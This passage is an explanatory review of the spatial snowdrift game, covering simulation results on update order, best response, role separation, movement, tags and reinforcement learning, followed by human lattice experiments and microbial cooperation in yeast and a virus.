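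The payoffs may explain why the order of updating matters so much in this game. Such patterns appear when T is between 1.8 and 2. Players also play against themselves, so a cooperator on a straight edge earns 6, while the defector facing it earns 3T, which is less because T is below 2. If the whole edge moves at once, it stays straight. If players move in random order, the advance leaves gaps one cell wide. A defector in such a gap has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T. Because T is above 1.8, this is more than 9, the most any cooperator can earn, so any neighbour that then revises its move will defect.

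Huberman and Glance also tried a delay, so that players revised their strategies one at a time but judged their neighbours by old scores. Cooperation survived better with the delay, and more players cooperated when the delay was longer.

Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994 that cooperators persist in many other settings, including some where players revise one at a time. Roca and colleagues' simulations mostly support this. Under proportional imitation, the order of updating had little effect on the final share of cooperators or the path towards it. Under unconditional imitation, it mattered mainly in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. Roca and colleagues place Huberman and Glance's game in this region, next to the border with the prisoner's dilemma.

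Other rules are more sensitive to whether players revise one at a time or all at once. Tomassini and colleagues found that, when players copied in proportion to payoff, revising one at a time produced more doves. Their explanation is that a dove who has just been copied gains a cooperating neighbour, which makes both doves more likely to be copied next. If everyone revises at once, the first dove may turn into a hawk just as its neighbour copies it, and neither benefits.

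With mixed strategies, the timing of updates determines whether a lattice raises or lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game. In EvoLudo's example, players in a well-mixed population cooperate about 30 per cent of the time. On a lattice, they cooperate about 10 per cent of the time if everyone updates at once, but more than 30 per cent if they update one at a time. These players follow a version of the Fermi rule, and their offspring differ slightly from them in how often they cooperate, so Roca and colleagues' finding for players with fixed moves doesn't apply here.

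## What raises cooperation again in the spatial snowdrift game?

A player that copies a successful neighbour adopts a move that worked elsewhere on the lattice. With four neighbours per player, a defector whose neighbours all cooperate earns 4(1 + v), the highest possible payoff. One of those cooperators may have only defectors as neighbours and earn 4(1 - v). If it copies the defector, it earns nothing, because all its neighbours also defect. Most remedies researchers have tried either prevent this kind of copying or change whom players meet.

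### Choosing a move instead of copying one

In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues used a best-response rule on a lattice of 100 by 100 players. A player that would earn more with the other move switches to it with a fixed probability. To decide, it needs to know its neighbours' moves but not their payoffs.

Suppose m of a player's k neighbours cooperate. By cooperating the player earns m + (k - m)(1 - v), and by defecting it earns m(1 + v). The difference is k(1 - v) - m, so cooperating earns more when m is less than k(1 - v). With eight neighbours and v = 0.2 the limit is 6.4, so a player cooperates if six or fewer neighbours do and defects if seven or eight do.

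Because m is a whole number, a small change in v usually changes nobody's choice. The share of cooperators therefore falls in steps as v rises, at multiples of 1/8 with eight neighbours and of 1/4 with four. Sysi-Aho and colleagues also looked for repeating patterns in which nobody wants to switch. In their simulations with eight neighbours, the share of cooperators stayed within the range of shares in these patterns.

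| v | A player cooperates if at most | Cooperators on the lattice | Cooperators in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/8 | 7 neighbours do | 75–89% | 88–100% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 6 | 67–80% | 75–88% |
| 1/4 to 3/8 | 5 | 50–67% | 63–75% |
| 3/8 to 1/2 | 4 | 50–67% | 50–63% |
| 1/2 to 5/8 | 3 | 44–50% | 38–50% |
| 5/8 to 3/4 | 2 | 33–50% | 25–38% |
| 3/4 to 7/8 | 1 | 22–33% | 13–25% |
| 7/8 to 1 | 0 | 11–25% | 0–13% |

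Under best response, about 70 per cent of players on the lattice cooperated at v = 0.2 and about 30 per cent at v = 0.8, compared with 80 and 20 per cent in a well-mixed population. This reverses the pattern under proportional imitation, where the lattice helps cooperators only at very low v and they die out at about v = 0.78. Cooperators can't die out under best response, because a player with only defecting neighbours always gains by cooperating.

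Swapping the two moves and replacing v with 1 - v leaves the rule unchanged, so the shares at v = 0.2 and v = 0.8 add up to about 100 per cent. The lattice moves both shares towards one half, whereas weak-selection imitation by pairwise comparison moves them away from it.

Average payoffs improve on the lattice even where cooperators become rarer. With shared costs, only meetings between two defectors bring the average payoff below 1. In a well-mixed population these make up v² of all meetings, so the average payoff per game is 1 - v². Below v = 1/8, every defector on the lattice ends up with eight cooperating neighbours under best response, so no two defectors meet and the average is 1. At v = 0.8, a lattice with 30 per cent cooperators averages at least 0.56, compared with 0.36 in a well-mixed population.

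The probability of switching affected only how fast the population settled, and the starting share of cooperators made little difference. Players revised their moves one at a time. If all dissatisfied players switched at once, the share of cooperators could swing back and forth, because players with many defecting neighbours would all start cooperating.

Best response raises cooperation only in the snowdrift game, since in the donation game it leads straight to universal defection. Takesue shows that it can also fail in a snowdrift game with a third option, an individual solution. A player who chooses this option gets the benefit b at a fixed cost d, whatever its neighbours do. If c is the cost of the whole job, as in the story of the two drivers, d lies between c/2 and c, so solving the problem alone costs less than doing the whole job for two but more than sharing it.

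For cooperation to spread where most players go it alone, a player with just one cooperating neighbour must earn the most by cooperating too. With four neighbours, such a player earns 4b - 7c/2 by cooperating, b by defecting and 4b - 4d by going it alone. Cooperating is therefore best if b is above 7c/6 and d is above 7c/8, or 2.33 and 1.75 when c = 2. In the simulations with b = 2.6, cooperators and defectors appeared once d passed 1.75, but with b = 2.2 they became common only when d was close to 2.

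With eight neighbours, the limit for b falls to 2.14 and the limit for d rises to 1.875. With fewer neighbours, cooperation can therefore survive when the individual solution has a lower cost, but it needs a larger benefit. Having few neighbours often narrowed the range in which cooperators survive in this game under best response, whereas Takesue had earlier found that networks widened it under imitation.

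The individual solution almost disappears if the benefit is large enough. When c = 2, this happens above b = 5 with four neighbours and above b = 2.6 with eight. A player keeps using the individual solution only while all its neighbours defect, and at these values of b some of them start to cooperate.

### Taking opposite roles

On a lattice with four neighbours, players can avoid all meetings between defectors by arranging themselves like the squares of a chessboard.

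```
 C  D  C  D
 D  C  D  C
 C  D  C  D
 D  C  D  C
```

Each player's four neighbours all play the opposite strategy, which makes each player's strategy the best reply to its neighbours. For every v between 0 and 1, switching would lower a cooperator's payoff from 4(1 - v) to 0 and a defector's from 4(1 + v) to 4.

On the chessboard, only half the population cooperates, but with shared costs the average payoff is as high as if everyone did. At v = 0.4, a well-mixed population has more cooperators, 60 per cent, but its average payoff is lower, 0.84 compared with 1 on the chessboard. The share of cooperators is therefore a poor guide to how well a population does in the snowdrift game. However, the chessboard's benefits are shared unequally, and at v = 1/2 a defector earns three times as much as a cooperator.

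Players who follow best response can maintain this arrangement, but players who imitate can't, because all of a cooperator's neighbours earn more than it does. Takesue cites several studies in which best-response players formed chessboard patterns.

Szolnoki, Xie and colleagues (2011), in *Imitating emotions instead of strategies in spatial games elevates social welfare*, reached such a pattern by imitation. Each player has one probability of cooperating with neighbours who earn no more than it does and another for neighbours who earn more, so it can cooperate with one neighbour and defect against the next. Players copy these probabilities instead of moves. They copy each one separately from a random neighbour under the Fermi rule, with β = 2 and four neighbours per player.

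In nearly all the simulated snowdrift games, the whole population ended up always cooperating with poorer neighbours and never with richer ones. When two neighbours have different payoffs, the richer one cooperates and the poorer one defects, so half of all moves are cooperative. The final patterns looked like a chessboard, with players who mostly cooperated next to players who mostly defected. Players also cooperated with richer neighbours only when T was slightly above 1, and then everyone cooperated.

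With this attitude, one player in each pair cooperates and the other defects, without either having to work out its best reply. It also works against lasting inequality, since the richer player earns S and the poorer one earns the higher payoff, T. The results were similar under the death-birth rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, players also came to help poorer neighbours, as long as S was not too far below zero.

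The role-separated state that Szolnoki and colleagues call socially optimal is optimal only if T + S is at least 2. With T = 1.2 and S = 0.2, players in opposite roles average 0.7, less than the 1 each would earn if everyone cooperated.

### Counting the neighbours' success

Another remedy lets players keep copying moves but changes how they measure success. In *Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas* (Wang, Murks and colleagues, 2011), a player's fitness is a weighted average of its own payoff and its neighbours' average payoff. Players still pick a random neighbour and follow the Fermi rule, but they compare fitness instead of payoffs. Wang and colleagues varied the weights from equal weighting to counting only the higher of the two figures.

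Cooperation did best with equal weights. In the borderline game with four neighbours, equal weights let cooperators survive up to T = 1.82, compared with 1.42 when only the higher figure counted. The ordering was the same in the snowdrift game, but the gain was smaller.

A calculation for a lone cooperator among defectors shows why equal weights help. With four neighbours, the cooperator earns 4 - 4v and each defector beside it earns 1 + v, so the cooperator is ahead only if v is below 3/5. With equal weights, the cooperator's fitness is

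(4 - 4v + 1 + v)/2 = (5 - 3v)/2.

The defector's neighbours are the cooperator and three defectors who earn nothing, so they average 1 - v. Its fitness is

(1 + v + 1 - v)/2 = 1.

The cooperator is now ahead at every v below 1. Equal weights also limit the success of a lone defector among cooperators, because its defection lowers its neighbours' payoffs. Its lead over each neighbour shrinks from 5v to 1.5v.

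With eight neighbours, equal weights raise the lone cooperator's limit by less than with four, from 0.78 to 0.87 against a defector directly beside it and to 0.93 against one on a diagonal. Many of the defector's neighbours are then also neighbours of the cooperator and earn something from it. This may partly explain why the weights mattered most with four neighbours, a result for which Wang and colleagues could find no precise reason.

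### Mixed strategies

Hauert found that a lattice can raise cooperation in the snowdrift game when players use mixed strategies and revise them one at a time. But the players don't separate into cooperators and defectors, because they choose at random in every meeting. If everyone cooperates half the time, both players defect in a quarter of meetings and the average payoff is 0.75, compared with 1 for a chessboard pattern with the same amount of cooperation.

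### Empty sites and movement

Empty sites in a lattice can shield a group of cooperators from defectors, but in the snowdrift game they also lower the cooperators' payoffs. A cooperator earns S from a defecting neighbour and nothing from an empty site, while a defector earns nothing from either.

Vainstein and Arenzon tested the balance between these effects on four-neighbour lattices with unconditional imitation. At T = 1.4 and high S, cooperators were less common than in a well-mixed population when the lattice was nearly empty or full, but could be more common when players occupied 50 or 70 per cent of the sites.

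Results at very low densities give little information about the game, because most players there have no neighbours to copy and so keep their starting moves. Half the players start as cooperators, so the share of cooperators stays near one half whatever the payoffs.

Vainstein and Arenzon also let players move. Each player picks a neighbouring site at random and, if it is empty, moves there with a fixed probability. The effect depends on whether players copy before or after they move.

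If players copy strategies before they move, movement helps cooperation much more in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators survive only at high densities. A low probability of moving works better than a high one, because movement carries cooperators away from their clusters. In one snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and 30 per cent of the sites occupied, cooperators still formed large regions without defectors.

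If players move after playing but before copying, they compare payoffs earned in different places. A cooperator that has just earned 1 from a cooperating neighbour may land beside a defector that has earned nothing, and the defector then copies it. A defector that has just exploited someone may also land beside a lone cooperator, which then copies the defector. In the borderline game with T = 1.4 and players who moved whenever they could, the first kind of encounter outweighed the second once more than about 18 per cent of the sites were occupied, and cooperators took over completely up to a density of about 73 per cent. When players moved between playing and copying, cooperators also took over in most of the other games on the map, except some with high T and low S.

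Movement helps cooperation less when players learn whether to move. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) studied the same borderline game with T = 1.4, but let each player learn from its own rewards whether to copy its best neighbour or to move. Defectors mostly moved and invaded groups of cooperators, and cooperation disappeared at almost every density and speed. When players could also stay put and change nothing, cooperators survived in conditions where they had died out before. These players also revised one at a time and acted at random 15 per cent of the time, so learned movement may not be the only reason the results differ from the earlier ones.

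### Tags

*Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025) combined empty sites in the snowdrift game with tags, which are visible marks, such as colours, that players can use to decide whom to help. Each player helped everyone, nobody, only players with the same tag, or only players with a different tag. Players had four neighbouring sites and copied the strategy of their most successful neighbour. Empty sites always made up 30 per cent of the lattice, either scattered or in large clumps, so the simulations measured the effect of their arrangement, not their presence.

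With eight tags, scattered gaps and v = 0.1, close to 90 per cent of the players ended up helping everyone, even in runs that began with several times as many defectors as unconditional cooperators. When the gaps formed large clumps, players who helped only their own tag took over. They also prevailed at v = 0.5, for every number of tags and arrangement of gaps. At v = 0.9, defectors took over if there were only two tags and the gaps formed clumps.

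The figure of 90 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a well-mixed population without tags also has 90 per cent cooperators at v = 0.1. These tags aren't well suited to separating roles either, because two players who help only their own tag make the same move whenever they meet. They both cooperate if their tags match and otherwise both defect, and mutual defection is the worst result in the snowdrift game.

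### Learning from one's own rewards

In reinforcement learning, players try out moves and learn to prefer those that have brought them rewards. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, contrast this with imitation, in which players must know both the moves and the payoffs of others. A learner needs only its own rewards and what it can observe of its surroundings. It can also learn different moves for different situations, whereas an imitator copies the same move regardless of its own situation.

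The most common method is Q-learning. Each player keeps a table with a value for each move in each situation and usually picks the move with the highest value. Occasionally it tries a random move. After each round it updates the value of the move it has just made:

new value = (1 - α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation).

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ determines how much future rewards count. In the prisoner's dilemma studies that Zheng and colleagues review, cooperation between two players is highest when α is low and γ is high, so that players retain past experience and give future rewards substantial weight.

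Cooperation also depends on what players can observe. In another experiment by Mangold and colleagues, players in the borderline game knew only their own last move and their payoff. They couldn't form protective clusters, and few cooperated on a full lattice. But cooperation never disappeared, even at high T, because players who all defect earn nothing and have no reason to prefer defecting.

The review discusses cooperation mainly in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, but researchers have also tested Q-learning in the snowdrift game on lattices. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 players with four, six or eight neighbours each in *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning*. A player's state consisted of its own last move and the number of neighbours who cooperated in the last round.

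Over wide ranges of v, the players settled into regions where neighbours tended to make opposite moves. When each player had four neighbours, these regions were chessboard patterns, separated by irregular borders where the patterns didn't line up. Changing v within these ranges altered mainly the borders, so the share of cooperators hardly changed.

With six or eight neighbours, the lattice contains triangles, and three mutual neighbours can't all make opposite moves. Ding and colleagues found that the players caught in this position tended to cooperate at low v and defect at high v, which produced several patterns with different shares of cooperators. The last column of the table gives the range of v in which nobody in the pattern could gain by switching. These ranges are calculated from the best-response condition, with alternating rows as the example for the equal mix with eight neighbours.

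| Neighbours | Share of cooperators in the pattern | Nobody gains by switching if |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | v is between 0 and 1 |
| 6 | 2/3 | v is below 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/3 | v is above 1/2 |
| 8 | 3/4 | v is below 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/2 | v is between 1/4 and 3/4 |
| 8 | 1/4 | v is above 3/4 |

Ding and colleagues show examples for eight neighbours at v = 0.2, 0.65 and 0.9, which fall into the three ranges in that order. At v = 0.9, the matching pattern has 25 per cent cooperators, against 10 per cent in a well-mixed population and none on a lattice of players who follow proportional imitation. At v = 0.2, it has 75 per cent, slightly fewer than the well-mixed 80 per cent. Learning therefore has much the same effect as best response. This is plausible because α and γ were both 0.1 in these examples, so players gave little weight to the future and mostly learned which move had the highest immediate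 payoff.

Such short-sighted players can do well in the snowdrift game because they benefit immediately from making the opposite move to their opponent's. In the prisoner's dilemma, players benefit from cooperating only if it leads others to cooperate later. A higher learning rate generally made the patterns in the snowdrift game less stable and narrowed the ranges in which they appeared.

Takesue writes that reinforcement learning, like imitation, often sustains cooperation through compact clusters. The studies cited for this claim cover punishment and public goods games, so the claim need not conflict with the opposite moves that Ding and colleagues found in the snowdrift game.

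In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave 50 copies of a small language model different personalities and had them play a prisoner's dilemma on networks, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Over 20 rounds, both players cooperated in 48 per cent of meetings on a regular network where each agent had four neighbours. The rate was 37 per cent when half the links were rewired at random and 42 per cent on a network with a few highly connected players. Qiu reports that regular networks also did better than random ones in the snowdrift game. Each agent chose a separate move for each neighbour, based on its personality, their shared history and how its neighbours had behaved. Personalities stayed fixed and no agent copied a more successful neighbour's strategy, so the simulation doesn't test imitation.

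## What have experiments with people and microbes found?

In simulations of the snowdrift game, imitation on a lattice usually leaves fewer cooperators than in a well-mixed population. A direct test of this needs payoffs known to be those of a snowdrift game, players or cells that keep the same neighbours, and strategies that spread by something like imitation. Most experiments meet only one or two of these conditions.

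### The two games in pairs and small groups

Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) compared the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*. They recruited 96 students at the University of Lausanne and paired them anonymously. Each pair played one of the two games for 12 rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. In each round, players held up a card marked C or D and received Monopoly money. The four players with the highest totals in each game won between 10 and 40 Swiss francs.

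| | R | S | T | P | Rounds in which players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 300 | -100 | 400 | 0 | 29% |
| Snowdrift game | 200 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 48% |

In both games, a player facing a cooperator earned 100 more by defecting than by cooperating. Against a defector, defecting earned 100 more than cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma but 100 less in the snowdrift game. Mutual cooperation paid less in the snowdrift game, which if anything made cooperation less attractive there. The students still cooperated more often in the snowdrift game, probably because of the better payoff for cooperating with a defector.

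With these payoffs, v is 1/2 and a well-mixed population would settle at 50 per cent cooperators, close to the 48 per cent that Kümmerli and colleagues observed. This agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because students choosing at random would also have cooperated about half the time. A snowdrift game with a stable share of cooperators far from one half would be a stricter test.

With shared costs, a pair loses money only when both players defect, so the students' earnings show how often that happened. Two players who took turns shovelling would each have earned 2,400 over 12 rounds, but the students averaged about 1,740. Both players must therefore have defected in about 27 per cent of rounds, as expected if each cooperated at random 48 per cent of the time. On average, the pairs did no better than chance at taking opposite roles.

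Many players did respond to their partner's previous move. Kümmerli and colleagues classed 20 per cent of players as tit-for-tat players, who usually cooperated after exploiting their partner. Another 33 per cent followed a rule called Pavlov, which repeats a move after a high payoff and changes it after a low one, so they usually kept defecting after exploiting their partner. Both groups earned more than the remaining players, and their numbers were similar in the two games. However, each student had only one partner and couldn't see how other pairs were doing, so the experiment tested neither imitation nor the effect of a lattice.

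In *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021) looked for imitation in both games. Their 286 participants played online in groups of four for six rounds. In each round, everyone put between 0 and 10 units into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each unit returned only half a unit to the person who gave it, so in the prisoner's dilemma players always earned the most by giving nothing.

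In the snowdrift version, everybody lost the round's earnings if the pot contained fewer than 10 units. A player whose partners gave nothing could put in 10 units and get 5 back, which was better than getting nothing. If the partners had already put in 10, the player did best by giving nothing.

Some participants could see the group's average contribution and the contributions of its highest earner and the winner of a quiz. Their own contributions followed the highest earner's more than the other two, but the effect was small, and Watson and colleagues found no clear difference between the games. Of the participants who answered a question about whether they had used this information, only 28 per cent said they had.

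According to the fitted model, people who could see this information gave 4.9 units on average in the prisoner's dilemma and 5.8 in the snowdrift game. Without it, people gave 6.1 and 6.4. The snowdrift game may therefore have raised contributions, but the uncertainty range for the effect included zero. Cooperators could not form clusters because all four members of a group shared one pot.

*If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) reports an experiment with snowdrift payoffs that tested whether severe punishment works better than mild punishment at the same cost to the punisher. Severe punishment worked clearly better only when people were very unlikely to cooperate without punishment.

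### People on lattices

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, put 400 biology students in groups of 16, each on a virtual four-by-four lattice. In each of 25 rounds, every student chose one move to play against all four neighbours and could then compare payoffs with them. The payoffs were R = 0.30, S = 0, T = 0.40 and P = 0.10 euros, making this a donation game with a benefit three times the cost.

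In 15 of the groups, students kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other 10, the experimenters moved everyone to a new random site each round, which broke up any clusters. Cooperation began at about 70 per cent in both treatments and then declined in much the same way, although it should have lasted longer with fixed neighbours if clusters protected cooperators. The groups with fixed neighbours formed no stable clusters.

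One reason is that students often changed their move even when all four neighbours had made the same move as they had, so they were not copying anyone. Cooperators in this position switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, based on only 45 cases, and defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. If four cooperators each switch with probability 0.28, the chance that all four still cooperate in the next round is only about 27 per cent. Such a cluster is likely to break up before its members can benefit much from one another.

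At the start, 62 per cent of the students' choices agreed with unconditional imitation, which is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from choosing between the two moves at random. Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the choices with a model in which players at first imitated their best neighbour 24 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random.

Agreement reaches about 85 per cent by the last round on their fitted curve. Part of this increase may have little to do with copying, because as cooperation declined, more defectors were surrounded only by defectors, and those who simply kept defecting also counted as imitators.

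Students were more likely to switch to a neighbour's move when that neighbour had earned more. The effect was too weak for unconditional imitation to describe their choices, but strong enough that formulas for weak selection may not always apply. It's also hard to tell why a student switched. Defectors usually earned more than the cooperators beside them, so a cooperator who switched to defection could have been copying a successful neighbour or could have been tired of being exploited.

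A lattice of 16 players leaves little room for clusters, so later experiments used larger ones. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, people played on a 13 by 13 lattice. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) put 625 people on a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and another 604 on an uneven network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Both studies used the borderline game, with R = 7, T = 10 and S = P = 0.

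*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* simulated unconditional imitation with the lattice and payoffs from its own experiment. Cooperation ended at either zero or close to 100 per cent, depending on how the run started, and never settled at the level observed in people. More than 70 per cent of the participants' choices matched the best neighbour's move, but as with Traulsen's students, many of these matches could have been due to chance.

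In Gracia-Lázaro's experiment, cooperation fell from about 60 to 30 per cent on the lattice and followed a nearly identical curve on the uneven network. Participants' next moves could be predicted in part from their own last move and their neighbours' moves, but not from their neighbours' payoffs, which they could also see. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated. Among those who had just defected, this tendency disappeared or reversed slightly. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call players with this pattern moody conditional cooperators.

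The same people then played 59 rounds with neighbours who changed every round, and cooperation was low from the start. This comparison of fixed and changing neighbours is less reliable than Traulsen's, because the players had already been through 51 rounds in which cooperation declined. The comparison between the lattice and the uneven network doesn't have this problem, since different people played on each.

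*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted that the network would not affect the level of cooperation. Its model replaced imitators with cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and cooperation reached the same level on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. Imitators at the edge of a cluster may keep cooperating because they copy the high earners inside it, but moody conditional cooperators ignore payoffs.

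### When do fixed neighbours help?

Rand and colleagues proposed in 2014 that fixed networks can support cooperation among people if the ratio of benefit to cost is larger than the number of neighbours. This condition, b > kc, also applies to the death-birth rule under weak selection. Traulsen's experiment did not meet it, because the ratio was 3 and each player had four neighbours.

In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) chose payoffs that met the 2014 proposal's condition that the benefit-to-cost ratio exceed the number of neighbours. With R = 5, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 1, the benefit was five times the cost, and each player had four neighbours on a four by four lattice. Based on that proposal, they expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation. Over 50 rounds with 144 participants, cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent. By Grujić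 and Lenaerts's formula, Gracia-Lázaro's lattice also met the condition, and cooperation was low there too.

Every group in Grujić and Lenaerts's experiment had fixed neighbours, so the result doesn't show how much cooperation there would have been with changing ones. Fixed neighbours may still have helped a little, and their effect may be easier to see when the benefit is well above the threshold. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* cites experimental evidence that fixed neighbours increased cooperation when players had two neighbours and the benefit was six times the cost, but not when it was twice the cost.

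The same paper reproduces this difference in simulations where players learn from their own rewards and never copy anyone. A benefit from fixed neighbours is therefore not evidence that people copy each other.

Grujić and Lenaerts tested whether people imitate successful neighbours by varying what participants could see. Eighty saw their neighbours' moves and earnings, while the other 64 saw only the moves. Payoff differences influenced the first group more, as expected if people copy success, but mainly when the differences were large. In the fitted model, at a payoff gap of 10 points, people who could see earnings had a 44 per cent chance of switching, compared with 35 per cent for those who couldn't.

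This is better evidence of imitation than a match between a player's move and the best neighbour's, because both groups played the same game. However, the analysis probably overstates the certainty of the result, because it treats every decision as independent when the decisions came from only nine groups whose members influenced one another. Grujić and Lenaerts also note that players who see a neighbour earn much more may be reacting emotionally rather than deliberately trying to copy success.

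Even if people copy success, other influences on their choices are stronger. In another fitted model, having cooperated in the previous round raised a player's chance of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while each additional cooperating neighbour raised it by less than 3. A player surrounded by four cooperators was therefore only about 11 points more likely to cooperate than one surrounded by defectors.

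### The missing snowdrift experiment

Rescaling the payoffs so that R = 1 and P = 0 makes it possible to compare the games that people played.

| Experiment | T | S | Game | Number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kümmerli and colleagues | 1.33 | -0.33 | prisoner's dilemma | 1 |
| Kümmerli and colleagues | 1.50 | 0.50 | snowdrift | 1 |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 1.50 | -0.50 | prisoner's dilemma | 4 |
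| Grujić and Lenaerts | 1.25 | -0.25 | prisoner's dilemma | 4 |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 1.43 | 0 | borderline | 4, or 2 to 16 |

None of these lattice experiments used a snowdrift game, so they did not test the main prediction about that game. Watson and colleagues note that snowdrift experiments are rarer in general, perhaps because cooperation is harder to explain in the prisoner's dilemma.

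Changing one payoff in Traulsen's experiment, so that a cooperator facing a defector received 20 cents instead of nothing, would give it the same payoffs as Kümmerli's snowdrift game on a different scale. Researchers could then compare groups with fixed and changing neighbours to test whether a lattice lowers cooperation in people too.

Results from the prisoner's dilemma are a poor guide to what would happen in a snowdrift game. The best reply in a snowdrift game is to cooperate when few neighbours do, but moody conditional cooperators cooperate when many neighbours do. People might reverse this habit when the payoffs change, or they might keep it, as the tit-for-tat players in Kümmerli's snowdrift game suggest. If they kept it, neither the imitation models nor the best-response models would describe them well.

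### Yeast that share sugar

Microbes resemble the players in evolutionary models more closely than people do, because a type that grows faster leaves more descendants. But it's harder to establish which game microbes are playing.

The best-known case is yeast that feeds on sucrose. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) explain in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* that some strains secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose outside the cell. Other strains don't spend resources making the enzyme but still consume the sugar it releases. Both types can also take in sucrose directly, so a cell without any producers nearby can still feed.

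Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game depends on where the sugar goes. If it spread evenly through a large, stirred culture, a producer would gain no more from its own enzyme than any other cell, but only the producer would use resources to make it. Producers would then always grow more slowly than non-producers, as in a prisoner's dilemma. For a snowdrift game, producers must keep enough of the sugar to grow faster than non-producers when producers are rare, and they must lose this advantage when they are common.

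Researchers have described the same yeast enzyme in terms of both games. The title of Greig and Travisano's 2004 paper refers to the prisoner's dilemma, and the title of a 2009 paper by Gore and colleagues refers to the snowdrift game. In 2010, Fu and colleagues reviewed the yeast work and experiments on sticklebacks that approach a predator to inspect it. They concluded that the data either could not distinguish between the two games or seemed to favour the snowdrift game.

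Meadows (2010) reports in *The Upside of Slackers* that about a tenth of yeast strains don't secrete invertase. This figure counts strains, not cells competing in the same place, so it doesn't show that a mixed culture would settle at 90 per cent producers and can't be used to calculate v.

MacLean and colleagues found that a mixture of producers and non-producers can do better than producers alone. In the snowdrift game with shared costs, a mixture can't do better than cooperators alone, because T + S equals 2R. The comparison is loose, since yeast cells interact in large numbers rather than in pairs, but it suggests that the standard snowdrift payoffs don't fit this case. "Cheat" may also be a misleading name for a non-producer, since its presence can help the population grow.

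Growing yeast on a surface can change the payoffs as well as which cells are neighbours. A photograph with Meadows's article shows producers and non-producers competing on agar, a gel, where sucrose was at first the only carbon source. The producers formed large colonies and the non-producers formed small ones. A plausible reason is that producers on a gel keep more of the sugar they release than they would in a stirred liquid.

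In the lattice models, S is the same whether players mix freely or interact only with fixed neighbours. But if producers keep more sugar on agar, their S rises. Any difference between results in a flask and on a plate could then come from the higher S, the clustering, or both.

### Yeast in clumps, and a virus

*Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes another yeast whose interactions may fit a snowdrift game. Some cells form clumps that settle well in liquid. Others attach themselves to the clumps and settle with them, without the burden of building one. The clump-formers have an advantage when they are rare, but the others exploit them when they are common, as expected in a snowdrift game.

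The advantage also depends on how crowded the cells are. Exploiters do well in dense cultures, where they often meet clumps they can attach to, but struggle to persist in sparse ones, even though they grow faster by themselves. Two cultures with the same proportions of each type can therefore favour different types. Adding cells of one type without removing any of the other changes both the proportions and the density, so researchers who do this may mistake an effect of crowding for a property of the game.

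The clearest reported change from one game to the other comes from phi-6, a virus that infects bacteria. According to Fu and colleagues, Turner and Chao showed in 1999 that these viruses were in a prisoner's dilemma and failed to cooperate. In 2003, they reported that selection had changed the payoffs and turned the game into a snowdrift game. This is a biological counterpart to the models in which payoffs evolve, but it doesn't show whether the change would turn compact clusters into branched ones.

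### Can the shape of a cluster reveal the game?

Payoffs are hard to measure in microbes, so it would be useful to infer the game from the shape of the clusters, as Fu and colleagues propose. But even in their simulations, compact clusters were compatible with either game.

The pattern also depends on how strategies spread, which is a more serious difficulty. Fu and colleagues tested their proposal only under proportional imitation and the Fermi rule. In a snowdrift game, unconditional imitation can produce broad, compact areas of cooperators even when cooperation has a high cost, and best response can produce a chessboard pattern. The students in Traulsen's experiment played a prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs and formed no stable clusters of any shape.

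Microbes reproduce by dividing, not by comparing payoffs with a neighbour, and a cell's descendants stay close by unless something moves them. A patch of producers may therefore be compact because all its cells descend from one ancestor. Likewise, clustering in the lattice models is the same in both games when selection is weak. In *Kluyveromyces lactis*, the clumps are physical structures whose shape depends partly on how the cells hold together.

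Thin branches are somewhat better evidence than compact patches, but a growing colony might branch for reasons unrelated to the game. Growing two strains that differ only in colour would be one way to check. Neither strain could exploit the other, so any pattern they formed would come from growth and chance alone. If producers and non-producers formed thinner patches under the same conditions, their interaction would be a more likely cause.

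A more direct test would be to mix the two types in different proportions, keep the total density constant and measure which grows faster. Non-producers should grow faster in every mixture if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a snowdrift game each type should outgrow the other when it is rare.

Even this test assumes that the payoffs don't change with the proportions of producers and non-producers, since a stag hunt with changing payoffs can also have a stable mixture. The result also applies only to the conditions tested. To learn which game the cells play on a surface, researchers would have to compare the growth there of producers beside non-producers with that of non-producers beside their own type.
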